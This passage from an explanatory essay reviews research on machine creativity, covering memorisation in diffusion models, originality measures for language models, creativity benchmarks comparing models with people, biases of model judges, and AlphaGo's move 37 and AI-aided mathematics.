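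### When a network copies

The theory predicts that a network able to learn the perfect score will memorise its training data, so a more powerful network may be less original. Levine and Weiss (2026) demonstrated this in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* by training several versions of a standard network on the same 1,000 photographs of celebrities and starting each from the same random noise. The usual version, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it again, produced fairly realistic faces that matched nobody in the training set. A version that shrank the picture four times, and so took in more of it at once, mostly reproduced training photographs. A version that shrank it twice produced badly distorted faces.

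Locality can't be the whole explanation for the novelty in these results, even for convolutional networks. Levine and Weiss also cut the number of channels, which limits how much information the network carries, while leaving the window size unchanged, and the faces became blurred.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute locality to the statistics of the image data. Levine and Weiss reply that some of their networks copied and others did not, though all had the same data. Their reply shows that the data can't be the whole explanation either, but the data may still matter. Levine and Weiss conclude that a generator works well only if the biases of its design happen to suit the pictures it is learning to make.

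The training procedure also matters. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) points out that a network's design determines which functions it could learn, and that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, selects one of them. Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore differ in how much they copy.

In another of Levine and Weiss's experiments, a network whose hidden layers had 1,000 units reproduced its 1,000 training photographs exactly, while versions with 500 and 100 units did not. Another model, built from high-degree polynomials, produced some faces that closely resembled training photographs and others that were entirely new. Because one model can produce both, finding examples of one kind doesn't rule out the other.

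### Searching the web for borrowed phrases

Nobody has equations that predict a large language model's sentences from its training data, so researchers search the data for matching phrases. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) suspected that much of the apparent creativity of language models comes from the people who wrote the text on the web. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, they used this kind of search to compute a score called the Creativity Index.

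The index depends on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program finds every run of at least a chosen length that appears in both the text and a huge collection of web pages, then calculates the share of the text's words that lie outside these runs. It repeats this for a range of minimum lengths and adds up the shares. Take a ten-word sentence in which one run of six words appears on the web and no other run of five or more does. With a minimum of five or six words, the match covers six of the ten words, which leaves a share of 0.4. With a minimum of seven, there is no match and the share is 1. The total for these three lengths is 1.8, compared with 3 for a sentence with no matches.

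Lu and colleagues compared novels, poems and speeches by people with texts that language models wrote from the same opening sentences. They searched about 900 million web documents for matching wording, leaving out documents that copied or quoted the human works. On average, the human texts scored 66.2 per cent higher for originality than the models' texts, with a gap of 31.1 per cent for poems, 52.2 per cent for novels and 115.3 per cent for speeches. When the search also accepted close paraphrases, the gap for novels rose to 102.5 per cent.

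The models' phrases also came from fewer documents. Matching at least half the words of a text took an average of about 13 documents for machine writing and 41 for human writing. Telling a model to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to its score.

These figures are dated, since the models included GPT-3, the early ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, all far weaker than current ones. The human authors were professional writers and famous speakers, not a random sample of people who write. A match doesn't prove copying, because a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents and Lu and colleagues can't tell which of them, if any, a model learned it from. Copying can also go undetected, since companies train their models partly on private data that a search of the public web would miss. For GPT-4, Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the web with text written by other models. Human novels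 scored 30.3 per cent higher on this test too, but the result shows that GPT-4 wrote like other models, not that it copied anything.

A more basic problem with the index is that the random string, which fails the standard definition of creativity, would get an almost perfect score because that string appears nowhere on the web. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) similarly argues that tests measuring only novelty risk confusing randomness with creativity.

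### What professional writers call creative

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of novelty with the judgements of 26 professional writers hired to read short passages closely. In the main study, half of the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and two open language models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. The writers judged whether selected expressions made sense alone, made sense in context, and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The main study and a small follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 annotations in total.

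The training data of both OLMo models are public, so the researchers could calculate how unfamiliar each expression was from how often its words follow one another in those data. Each increase of one standard deviation in unfamiliarity roughly doubled the odds that the writers judged an expression creative. Yet even in the most unfamiliar quarter, they judged only about 9 per cent of expressions creative.

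The 91 per cent figure mainly reflects how rarely the writers marked anything as novel. They did so for only 7 per cent of all expressions, so at least 93 per cent of the whole collection failed to count as creative. The most unfamiliar quarter did slightly better than average. Still, anyone who used the measure to pick out creative phrases would be wrong about nine times in ten.

The measure also misses good phrases. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative were less unfamiliar than average. One of them, "Even when you're here, you're not here", consists entirely of ordinary words in an ordinary order. A writer praised it for showing the narrator's emotional distance, which no count of word sequences could detect. At the other extreme, GPT-5 described a character saying the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". That is certainly unfamiliar,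 but it failed the test of making sense in context. (Some readers may feel the chairs deserved a second opinion.)

Saakyan and colleagues found that in passages by the two OLMo models, the more unfamiliar an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. Passages by published authors showed no such trend. Ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar tendency to the OLMo passages, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the researchers had no access to either model's training data. The evidence for a trade-off between novelty and sense is therefore good for two open models but only suggestive for stronger ones.

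### Learning a punchline backwards

Language models may repeat their training data partly because of how they learn. This is hard to study with ordinary text, because people disagree about what is original and nobody can search everything a model has learned. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore built small tasks in which a program can check originality exactly.

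One task used by Nagarajan and colleagues imitates the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The riddle's writer presumably thought of "sneakers" first and then found two ideas that lead to it, although the word comes last. In the task, each of several "parents" has a set of "children", and every training example names two children of the same parent and then the parent. The model has to produce new examples, pairing siblings that did not appear together in training. The researchers treat this as a simple form of Boden's combinational creativity.

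One measure scores a model by the fraction of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are invalid and another 30 repeat training examples. If removing duplicates from the remaining 50 leaves 40, the score is 0.4. Unlike the Creativity Index, this measure gives no credit for nonsensical outputs.

Predicting one token at a time makes the task needlessly hard. When the model learns to predict the parent, it has already been given both children, so it only has to look up the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Because the shortcut works, the model gets no practice in choosing a parent first and then two of its children. Instead, it has to learn which children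 can follow which others, one pair at a time. With ten parents and 100 children each, there are only 1,000 links between parents and children, but nearly 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

The alternative is to train a model to predict all the tokens of an example together, so that it can't use earlier tokens of the answer to guess later ones. When Nagarajan and colleagues added this training for a two-billion-parameter language model, its score on the sibling task, and on a similar task about triangles, rose nearly fivefold. Small language models benefited little or not at all. Small text diffusion models, which also fill in many tokens at once, scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size. In almost all settings, low scores came mainly from repeating training examples, not from producing nonsense or repeatedly giving the same new answer.

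In two other tasks, models had to list links that could join into a circle or a line, which imitates inventing a solvable puzzle. These tasks represent exploratory creativity, and multi-token training helped with them too. Nagarajan and colleagues did not try to imitate transformational creativity.

They also found a source of variety other than temperature. They put a string of random characters before each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings to get new outputs. The model produced varied and original answers even when the program always took the most probable token. They say they don't fully understand why this works. A random start may let the model settle on a single plan early, instead of keeping many plans open at every step.

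The experiments show that next-token training can be an inefficient way to learn this kind of planning, not that it makes planning impossible. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training data grow, and they make no claim about models that have had reinforcement learning or that write out their reasoning. A model that reasons in writing could write down the punchline before it begins the riddle, which might remove the difficulty in the sibling task. But Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out candidates would be efficient when there are too many possibilities to list.

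### A proposed ceiling on creativity

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has made a broader argument about next-token prediction. In a University of South Australia press release (2025), he puts the maximum creativity of a language model at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and says that models are "capped at the level of an average human".

Cropley's argument applies the standard definition of creativity to the choice of the next token. Dolan (2025) explains in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* that Cropley multiplies effectiveness by novelty. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it fits, but everyone expects it. "Growling cloud" is novel but makes no sense. Cropley assumes that novelty falls linearly as effectiveness rises. If a token's effectiveness is its probability p, then its novelty is 1 − p and its creativity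 is p(1 − p). Tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09. The highest score is 0.25, at p = 0.5, which is the ceiling Cropley reports.

This formula would put the same ceiling on human writers. A language model assigns a probability to every token of any text, whoever wrote it, and p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, so no word in *Macbeth* could score higher than that. Cropley avoids this result by allowing people, but not models, to be highly novel and highly effective at once. That is the point in dispute, so the formula can't establish it.

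The 0.25 ceiling also depends on how one combines the two scores. Kim and Runco's formula, which takes the square root of the product, would give a ceiling of 0.5. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional creativity, but this means little unless human work has been scored by the same calculation.

Probability is not a good measure of effectiveness either. A word can have a low probability because it is wrong or because many other words would also be right. For example, a novelist could follow "Her name was" with any of several hundred suitable names. If there are 500 and all are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.002, and the formula rates every one as almost completely ineffective.

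A further problem with the argument is that a limit on the novelty of single tokens does not limit the novelty of the text they form. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Every step was fairly predictable, but the result is rare. If we applied the formula to the whole sequence, it would score about 0.000001, and longer texts would score even lower, however good they were. Rarity doesn't make a sequence valuable, since a dull sentence made of twenty such tokens is just as improbable as a brilliant one.

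Nagarajan and colleagues' results with random strings are also a counterexample to the assumed trade-off. Their models produced valid answers that were absent from the training data, even though they took the most probable token at every step and Cropley's measure rates such tokens as the least novel. The measure depends on how probable a token is under the model, which has little to do with Boden's historical novelty. A model could assign a probability close to 1 to a line of a proof that no mathematician has seen before.

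Cropley is right that just making a model more random is a poor way to make it creative. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes an experiment in which more randomness made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. Dolan notes that Cropley's analysis assumes a model that runs alone and chooses tokens by simple methods. He suggests that reinforcement learning might be adjusted to reward novelty without losing coherence.

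Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, has made models' wording less original. Lu and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. The Creativity Index fell by an average of 30.1 per cent when they counted only exact matches with existing text, but by only 8.9 per cent when they also counted close paraphrases. They suggest that the models had settled into a style that people like, which would explain why the wording lost more originality than the content. Their comparison doesn't cover training in which the reward comes from a proof checker.

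## How models compare with people on creativity tests and in writing

A phrase can be absent from a model's training data and still be one that an ordinary adult would easily think of. To compare models with people, researchers give both the same task and score the answers the same way. Most of the tasks come from psychology, and the most popular are divergent thinking tests, which call for many or unusual answers and are scored for originality.

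### A brick and ten nouns

In the Alternate Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers can count the uses and the different kinds of use, and judge how detailed and original they are. One simple measure of originality is rarity, scored as the share of people who did not give an answer. If 120 out of 200 people suggest using the brick as a doorstop, that answer scores 0.4, while a use that only one person suggests scores 0.995.

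*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) includes some real answers from top scorers. One person suggested a "Boho door stop" and a visual aid for explaining to one's parents why their old phone won't activate. One answer from the Chinese model Kimi K2 was a gavel for Zoom meetings that mutes everyone when slammed on the desk. The doorstop scores badly under the rarity rule, while the visual aid and the gavel probably score close to 1. But rarity depends on who else took the test. If the other 199 answers had also come from Kimi K2, the gavel might be as common as the doorstop.

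In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the nouns without a comparison group, using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. The program measures the similarity of each pair of words, which is near 1 for closely related words and near 0 for unrelated ones. It subtracts each similarity from 1 to get a distance, then multiplies the average distance by 100. For example, suppose somebody writes "cat", "dog" and "thimble", and the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and thimble, and 0.15 for dog and thimble. The distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.85, so the score is 65. Replacing "dog" with "justice" might raise it to about 90. In the full test, the program usually scores the first seven valid nouns, which make 21 pairs.

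Psychologists use these tests to try to predict who will do creative work outside the laboratory. The tests do this rather badly, according to the evidence reviewed in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). People's scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with their scores on the Alternate Uses Task. Alternate Uses scores correlate at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements people report, and one researcher found a correlation near zero. A correlation of 0.2 means that the scores account for 4 per cent of the variation in reported achievement. Even if the first correlation is 0.5 and the second 0.2, scores on the Divergent Association Task could still have no correlation with achievement, or a negative one.

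A high score is therefore weak evidence that a person is creative in the sense that matters to a publisher or a patent office. It is not evidence that a model is creative in that sense until someone has checked what models' scores correlate with.

### Above the average person, below the best

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared models' scores on the Divergent Association Task with those of about 100,000 people. The best models scored higher than the average person but lower than the most creative people. The models were from GPT-4's generation, and each of the main companies has replaced its model several times since.

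Comparisons disagree about whether people or models score higher on average. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite a comparison of 9,198 people with 215,542 answers from models, in which people scored slightly higher. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues give averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models. With gaps this small, the result can depend on which models and which people took part.

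Ten nouns are also a very small sample of anyone's creativity. Beaty and colleagues built a much broader test, AGC-Bench. They screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), and combined 67 text datasets into one test. It covers brainstorming, problem-solving, science, stories, figurative language and humour. One task is to explain how to realign a stuck metal desk drawer using objects such as a pair of pyjamas, a paint roller and an ice cube tray.

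Claude Opus 4.7 came first among the 83 models tested, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Models that did well in one of the six areas tended to do well in the other five. Beaty and colleagues measured this tendency with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain many scores. The largest factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variation in the scores, whereas in random data of the same size it seldom explained more than about 25 per cent. They call this factor *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

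They argue that *c* is related to general ability but separate from it. When they removed the part of the scores that a set of letter puzzles could predict, a single factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the remaining variation. But letter puzzles are a narrow measure of ability. The creativity scores correlated at 0.77 with a broad index of model capability, and at 0.69 with size among the 42 models whose size is public. A single strong factor is also expected in such a mixed group. If five-year-olds and adults took almost any set of tests together, the adults would do better on all of them, and one factor would explain most of the variation. The 81.5 per cent shows that better models are better at nearly every kind of verbal creativity in the test, but it is less persuasive as evidence of a distinct creative ability.

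An experiment that varied the instructions given to models supports *c* somewhat better. On five shorter tasks, telling models to "be creative" rather than "be effective" raised their scores about four times as much as switching on their written reasoning did.

Beaty and colleagues analysed the answers of 201 people and 80 models to the same five tasks. The top person scored 0.65 and the top model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53, measured in standard deviations from the average for each task. But even if people and models were equally good, a person would get the top score 71.5 per cent of the time, because 201 of the 281 analysed were people. People also made up roughly that share of the top 30. The best people and the best models therefore seem to be about equally good at these tasks.

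The five tasks also ranked the models differently from the full benchmark. Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 69th to third, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. Comparing models with people on only a few short tasks may therefore provide little information about the models that do best on longer and more varied work.

### Combining a whale with a mattress

Schapiro and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on the kind of creativity that Boden called combinational. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.) In their benchmark, KOMBINE, 35 models and 75 people had to find a link between two things with no known connection.

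For an association, they had to link the pair by a chain of true statements. Claude Opus 5 linked the radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, whose painting *The Starry Night* has swirls that depict the Milky Way. An analogy required two parallel chains and an invention based on them. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 noted that both have a covering that hosts small creatures, barnacles on the whale and dust mites on the mattress. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model invented a drone that grooms whales. A blend required an abstract description that fits both things, and then a new concept that inherits something from each.

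Models produced a valid association 59 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for people. The figures were 53 and 33 per cent for analogies, and 43 and 13 per cent for blends. People scored below nearly every model on each task, and blending was hardest for both groups.

Models usually failed at blending because they could not find a description that fitted both things. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate matrix with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which is a fair description of bread but not of photosynthesis. Among the leading models, only Claude Opus 4.6 found a valid description for that pair. When a model found a valid description, it described a coherent invention 97 per cent of the time.

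The rules partly explain the size of the gap between models and people. An association had to consist entirely of facts, which rewards general knowledge. Models filled their chains with names such as Galileo and London, while people tended to use everyday objects and feelings and to join them with phrases like "leads to". People did better on analogies than on associations, and models did better on associations, as one would expect if a shortage of facts was holding people back. An invalid answer scored zero on every measure, including originality, so a chain with one false link got no credit however original it was. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the people were online volunteers, not scientists or artists.

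KOMBINE is nevertheless good evidence that current models find valid connections between remote ideas more often than ordinary adults do under the same rules. Mednick and Koestler considered that skill central to creativity, so the result is important under their theories.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues worry that tests scoring the distance between words may not suit machines. Similarly, repeating strings of digits tests people's working memory but would be a pointless test for a computer, which can store a million digits. They wrote a simple program that picks words by their distances in the embedding. It has no ideas about anything, yet it scored 94.1 on the Divergent Association Task, far above the averages for both people and models. People can't look up embedding distances, so they have to reach remote words some other way.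 A language model could get the same score through a general capacity for remote association, a memorised list of unrelated words, or something like the program hidden in its parameters.

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues therefore checked whether the tests predict how models perform on other tasks. They gave the tests to 55 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the scores with results on other benchmarks. Scores on the Divergent Association Task correlated at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 with three benchmarks of creative writing. They still predicted all three after the researchers controlled for results on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so the task does measure something relevant to writing. Scores on Mednick's test, which asks for a word that links three others, also correlated with better writing, but that correlation largely disappeared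 after the researchers controlled for general capability.

None of the tests predicted whether a model would vary its answers when asked the same open question repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task but included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Each list is impressive alone, but the repetition suggests that each model is reusing one good answer.

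Training seems to contribute to this. For five models, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues compared the version that had only learned to predict text with the version developers had then trained to follow instructions. The later training raised the average score, the test's measure of creativity, from 77.4 to 81.4, but cut the number of different words a model used across its 40 lists from 296 to 97.

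Two of the three writing benchmarks use language models as judges, so a model could do well on them by writing what other models like. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether such judges agree with human readers. The study used 100 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and 100 more by five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human readers and an open language model rated all 200 without being told who wrote them.

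The readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The judging model gave every machine story a perfect 5 and rated the human stories lower on all eleven qualities that Tutone and colleagues asked about. Its ratings of how surprising the human stories were had almost no relation to the readers' ratings. Its creativity ratings depended mostly on how elaborate a story was, whereas the readers' were more closely related to novelty, surprise and value. Automatic measures did no better. For example, the Creativity Index, which looks for borrowed phrases, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings.

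The experiment used a single judging model, and the human and machine stories answered different prompts. But Beaty and colleagues found a similar bias in a separate collection of 718 stories. Readers gave people's stories 2.93 and GPT-4's stories 2.94, while a GPT judge gave people's stories 3.09 and GPT-4's 3.92. Beaty and colleagues also had a judging model score the answers from their 201 people and 80 models. On a scale from 10 to 50, it gave the models an average of 33.5 and the people 22.1. Warning it about bias narrowed the gap, with averages of 31.5 for the models and 24.1 for the people. A person had the highest score under the original scoring, which used embeddings.

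Whether people or models score higher can therefore depend on who or what does the scoring, and a win for models deserves little weight if it rests on a model's subjective ratings. KOMBINE also used models as judges, but mainly to check facts and coherence, which is safer than using them to judge surprise. When all three judging models agreed, human judges gave the same verdict 75 per cent of the time.

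### Novelists, poets and their imitators

Users of a Reddit forum set a fairly low standard for fiction. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all graduates or students of leading American creative writing programmes. The writers had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors in a passage of 200 to 450 words. They received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and an account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

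The writers and 131 lay readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which one a machine had written. No writer judged their own work. Hiding the source mattered because people tend to rate work lower when told that a machine made it. The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 44 per cent for the lay readers.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon next bought the books of 30 living authors on the list and fine-tuned GPT-4o, continuing its training on each author's complete works except the passage it would have to imitate. The writers now preferred the machine's version in 62 per cent of pairs and judged it closer to the author's style in 81 per cent. Lay readers preferred it in 69 per cent.

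Expert opinion is the better guide to quality here because the writers agreed with one another fairly well, while the lay readers hardly agreed at all. Lay readers often praised whatever was easiest to follow. One complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. But even experts doubted their own standards after Chakrabarty and Dhillon revealed which passages were machine-written. One writer worried about having chosen the more readable passage over the more unusual one.

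All three models are now old, so the 82.7 per cent figure is a poor guide to what today's models can do from a prompt. The reversal is more informative, because training an old model on a small collection of books was enough to produce it. Experts had apparently been objecting to the models' usual clichés and ornate phrasing, which further training could remove.

These results show that machines can write prose that good writers admire. They are much weaker evidence about originality. Each passage used events from the author's book and imitated the author's style, and 450 words left no room for a plot. The human writers were also imitating someone else rather than writing in their own voices.

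The psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak compared original work, though only one poem by a person and one by a model. In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025) describes spending three and a half months on "The Sifter", an 18-line poem about ageing and memory. It began with a line in a television drama, in which a dying prince speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for golden specks of happiness. Holyoak's house had recently burned down, and the line reminded him of the people in protective suits who had sifted through the ruins of the neighbourhood. Later, he saw sea grass swaying off a Swedish island and thought of breaking up the formal stanzas with short, bare fragments of memory.

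Given the same quotation, GPT-5 wrote an 18-line poem in well under a minute. It includes the couplet "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay." Two poets read both poems without being told which was which. Both preferred Holyoak's and identified GPT-5's, which one of them called a "closed system of platitudes".

The verdict is plausible, but one pair of poems is weak evidence for it, since two people guessing independently would both be right a quarter of the time. GPT-5 also had one attempt, a short prompt and no chance to revise, whereas Holyoak discarded ideas for months. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results suggest that some of the blandness came from the model's default style rather than a limit on what it could write. GPT-5 could at least identify what its own poem lacked. When Holyoak asked it to analyse "The Sifter", it described the contrast between the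 formal stanzas and the fragments, and Holyoak found nothing to dispute.

Holyoak accepts that a model trained on great poets might write something engaging, but maintains that it would not be authentic, just as a mark that looks like a footprint is fake unless a foot made it. This view defines art partly by its origin in a person's experience. That is close to the agency condition, and blind judging can't test it. Tutone and colleagues' readers rated the machine stories slightly higher for authenticity, so readers can't reliably detect authenticity in Holyoak's sense from the text alone.

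### One good answer and a thousand similar ones

Holyoak's judges saw only one poem by GPT-5, so they could not assess how much chatbots' poems resemble one another. A teacher could find this out by setting the same exercise for a class of pupils with chatbots.

KOMBINE measured this kind of homogeneity across models. Its 35 models invented 2,070 concepts, and one in five shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. Asked to blend opera with documentary film, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera". Both concepts used archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Such overlaps affected 37 per cent of blends but under 3 per cent of inventions based on analogies, and they were 2.3 times as likely between models from the same company. The overall figure would rise if more models took part, since each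 invention would have more chances of a match. Some pairs also have an obvious answer, and a group of people might well give similar answers too.

Patel and colleagues found that answers from different companies' models have grown more alike. They gave 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and 100 open-ended requests from real users. They sorted the models into nine successive groups by release date and measured the distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models. For the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single company was responsible, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and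 the distance fell every time.

Patel and colleagues call their study preliminary. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the program compared whole lists of uses, not single ideas. If newer models all write longer lists in the same format, their answers could look more alike even if the ideas were as varied as before. The measure also can't support their conclusion that models are becoming less creative, because two models that independently reach the same excellent idea would count as more alike than two that produce different bad ones.

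Similarity among answers still matters, because one model may supply lists to millions of people, while a person who takes the Alternate Uses Task hands in only one. Patel and colleagues cite several studies in which models matched or beat people on the creativity of single answers but produced a much narrower range of answers overall. They also describe an experiment in which writers who received ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative and better written than those of writers who worked alone, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

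Variety also affects how good the best work will be. Suppose that a model's stories average 70 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and people's stories average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, a story by the model will beat a story by a person about five times in six. But the best of a thousand stories will typically score a little over three standard deviations above the average, which is about 76 for the model and 92 for people. A system can therefore beat the average person and still lose to the best people, which is the pattern that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found.

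One good story is enough to show that a model can produce something new and valuable, provided that nobody picked it from many failures. A thousand equally good stories show that the first was no accident, which the ability account requires. But if the stories are all nearly the same, only the first adds anything new, and the model begins to resemble Langland-Hassan's guitar, which always sounds good but always plays the same chord. Only someone who reads several of the stories, such as an editor, can notice the repetition.

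Repetition is a serious fault in a model that writes novels, because readers want many different ones. It matters less in mathematics, where a conjecture needs only one proof, and repeating that proof in later attempts doesn't make it any less new.

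## What machine discoveries in games, mathematics and science show

Discovery is a stricter test of a machine than art, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, while readers may never agree about whether a story is good. A random string of letters can get a nearly perfect Creativity Index, but it would fail a proof check. A winning move or a faster algorithm also has the same value whoever found it. Novelty is easier to establish too, because specialists who have worked on a famous problem for decades are unlikely to have all missed a published solution.

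The test still has two gaps. A checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that anyone has a reason to care about it. A search of published work will miss an idea that exists only in someone's notes, and missed ideas of this kind caused several arguments in 2026.

### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, and there are around 10^170 legal positions, so no computer can examine them all. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

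AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A Go proverb recommends the fourth line for influence and the third for territory. According to Gigaom, live commentators could not tell at first whether the move was brilliant or a bug. Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move being used at 1 in 10,000. That figure was AlphaGo's estimate, based on the human games in its training data, of how likely a person was to play the move. Lee studied the board for some time and later called the move "creative and beautiful".

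The 1 in 10,000 figure shows only that the move was surprising. Most moves that no expert would play are terrible, and winning a game doesn't prove that any one move in it was good. There is better evidence that AlphaGo's style as a whole was valuable. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes how AlphaGo often left a local fight earlier than professionals thought wise and gained by doing so. It also crawled along the second line, known in another proverb as "the route to defeat", and players now study that sequence as an opening pattern.

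AlphaGo found such moves by combining imitation, self-play and search. Engineers first trained one neural network, the policy network, on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, until it could predict an expert's next move 56 per cent of the time. It then played 30 million games against earlier versions of itself, with training that rewarded winning instead of matching human moves. A second network, the value network, learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. Each of its 30 million training positions came from a different game, because when it was trained on several positions from the same game, it memorised who won.

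During a match, the program used both networks to build a tree of possible continuations. It followed a promising line, added a new move and estimated how good the resulting position was, partly by playing a quick simulated game to the end. It then used the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. To decide what to examine next, it added a bonus to each move's average result so far. The bonus was proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. A favourite with a P of 0.3 that has been tried 2,999 times therefore gets the same bonus as an untried move with a P of 0.0001, because 0.3 / 3,000 = 0.0001. As a result, the search eventually reached moves that almost no human would consider, and kept returning to those that did well. Finally, the program played the move it had tried most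 often.

Halina asks whether this amounts to insight, as psychologists who study animals use the word. In one of their experiments, food hangs from a perch on a long string, and some ravens get it on the first attempt by pulling up a length of string, stepping on it and pulling again. Psychologists usually explain this success by saying that the bird can try out actions in its head and has a general understanding of how things like string behave. Halina argues that AlphaGo's search is a form of the first ability, since it tests moves in simulation before making one. But AlphaGo lacks the general understanding. It could not play Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for occupying all four corners, although a human player can adapt to this change in minutes.

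This objection does not apply to current language models, which can read and apply a new set of rules. It is also weaker against AlphaGo's creativity than against its insight, as Halina accepts. People who learn that the second line leads to defeat may stop considering moves there, much as they stop seeing that a box of drawing pins could serve as a candle shelf. AlphaGo's narrow training left it less constrained by such advice.

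Boden defined a conceptual space as a way of thinking that some social group knows and values. Halina concludes from this definition that AlphaGo showed transformational creativity, because it radically changed how professionals think about Go. But AlphaGo changed none of the rules, so if the space is the set of legal games, move 37 was exploration. Kekulé also made his discovery by giving up his own assumption, whereas nothing suggests that AlphaGo ever had Go proverbs among its rules. AlphaGo mainly transformed the thinking of the people who studied its games.

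### A faster algorithm that experts thought impossible

The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that mathematics may have had its own move 37. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts 13 famous problems solved with the help of AI in 2026. From 2015 to 2025, people solved about three a year without it.

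One of the year's surprises concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to zero. The list −7, 2, 4 and 5 contains such a trio, since −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. Checking every trio in a list of n numbers takes roughly n³ steps, and a cleverer method takes n². Most computer scientists believed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They also believed that it could not go below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives one reason for these beliefs, that many people had tried and failed to do better, but notes that this is not mathematical evidence. Each problem also has some 15 to 20 equivalents, which would all become faster to solve if the original problem did.

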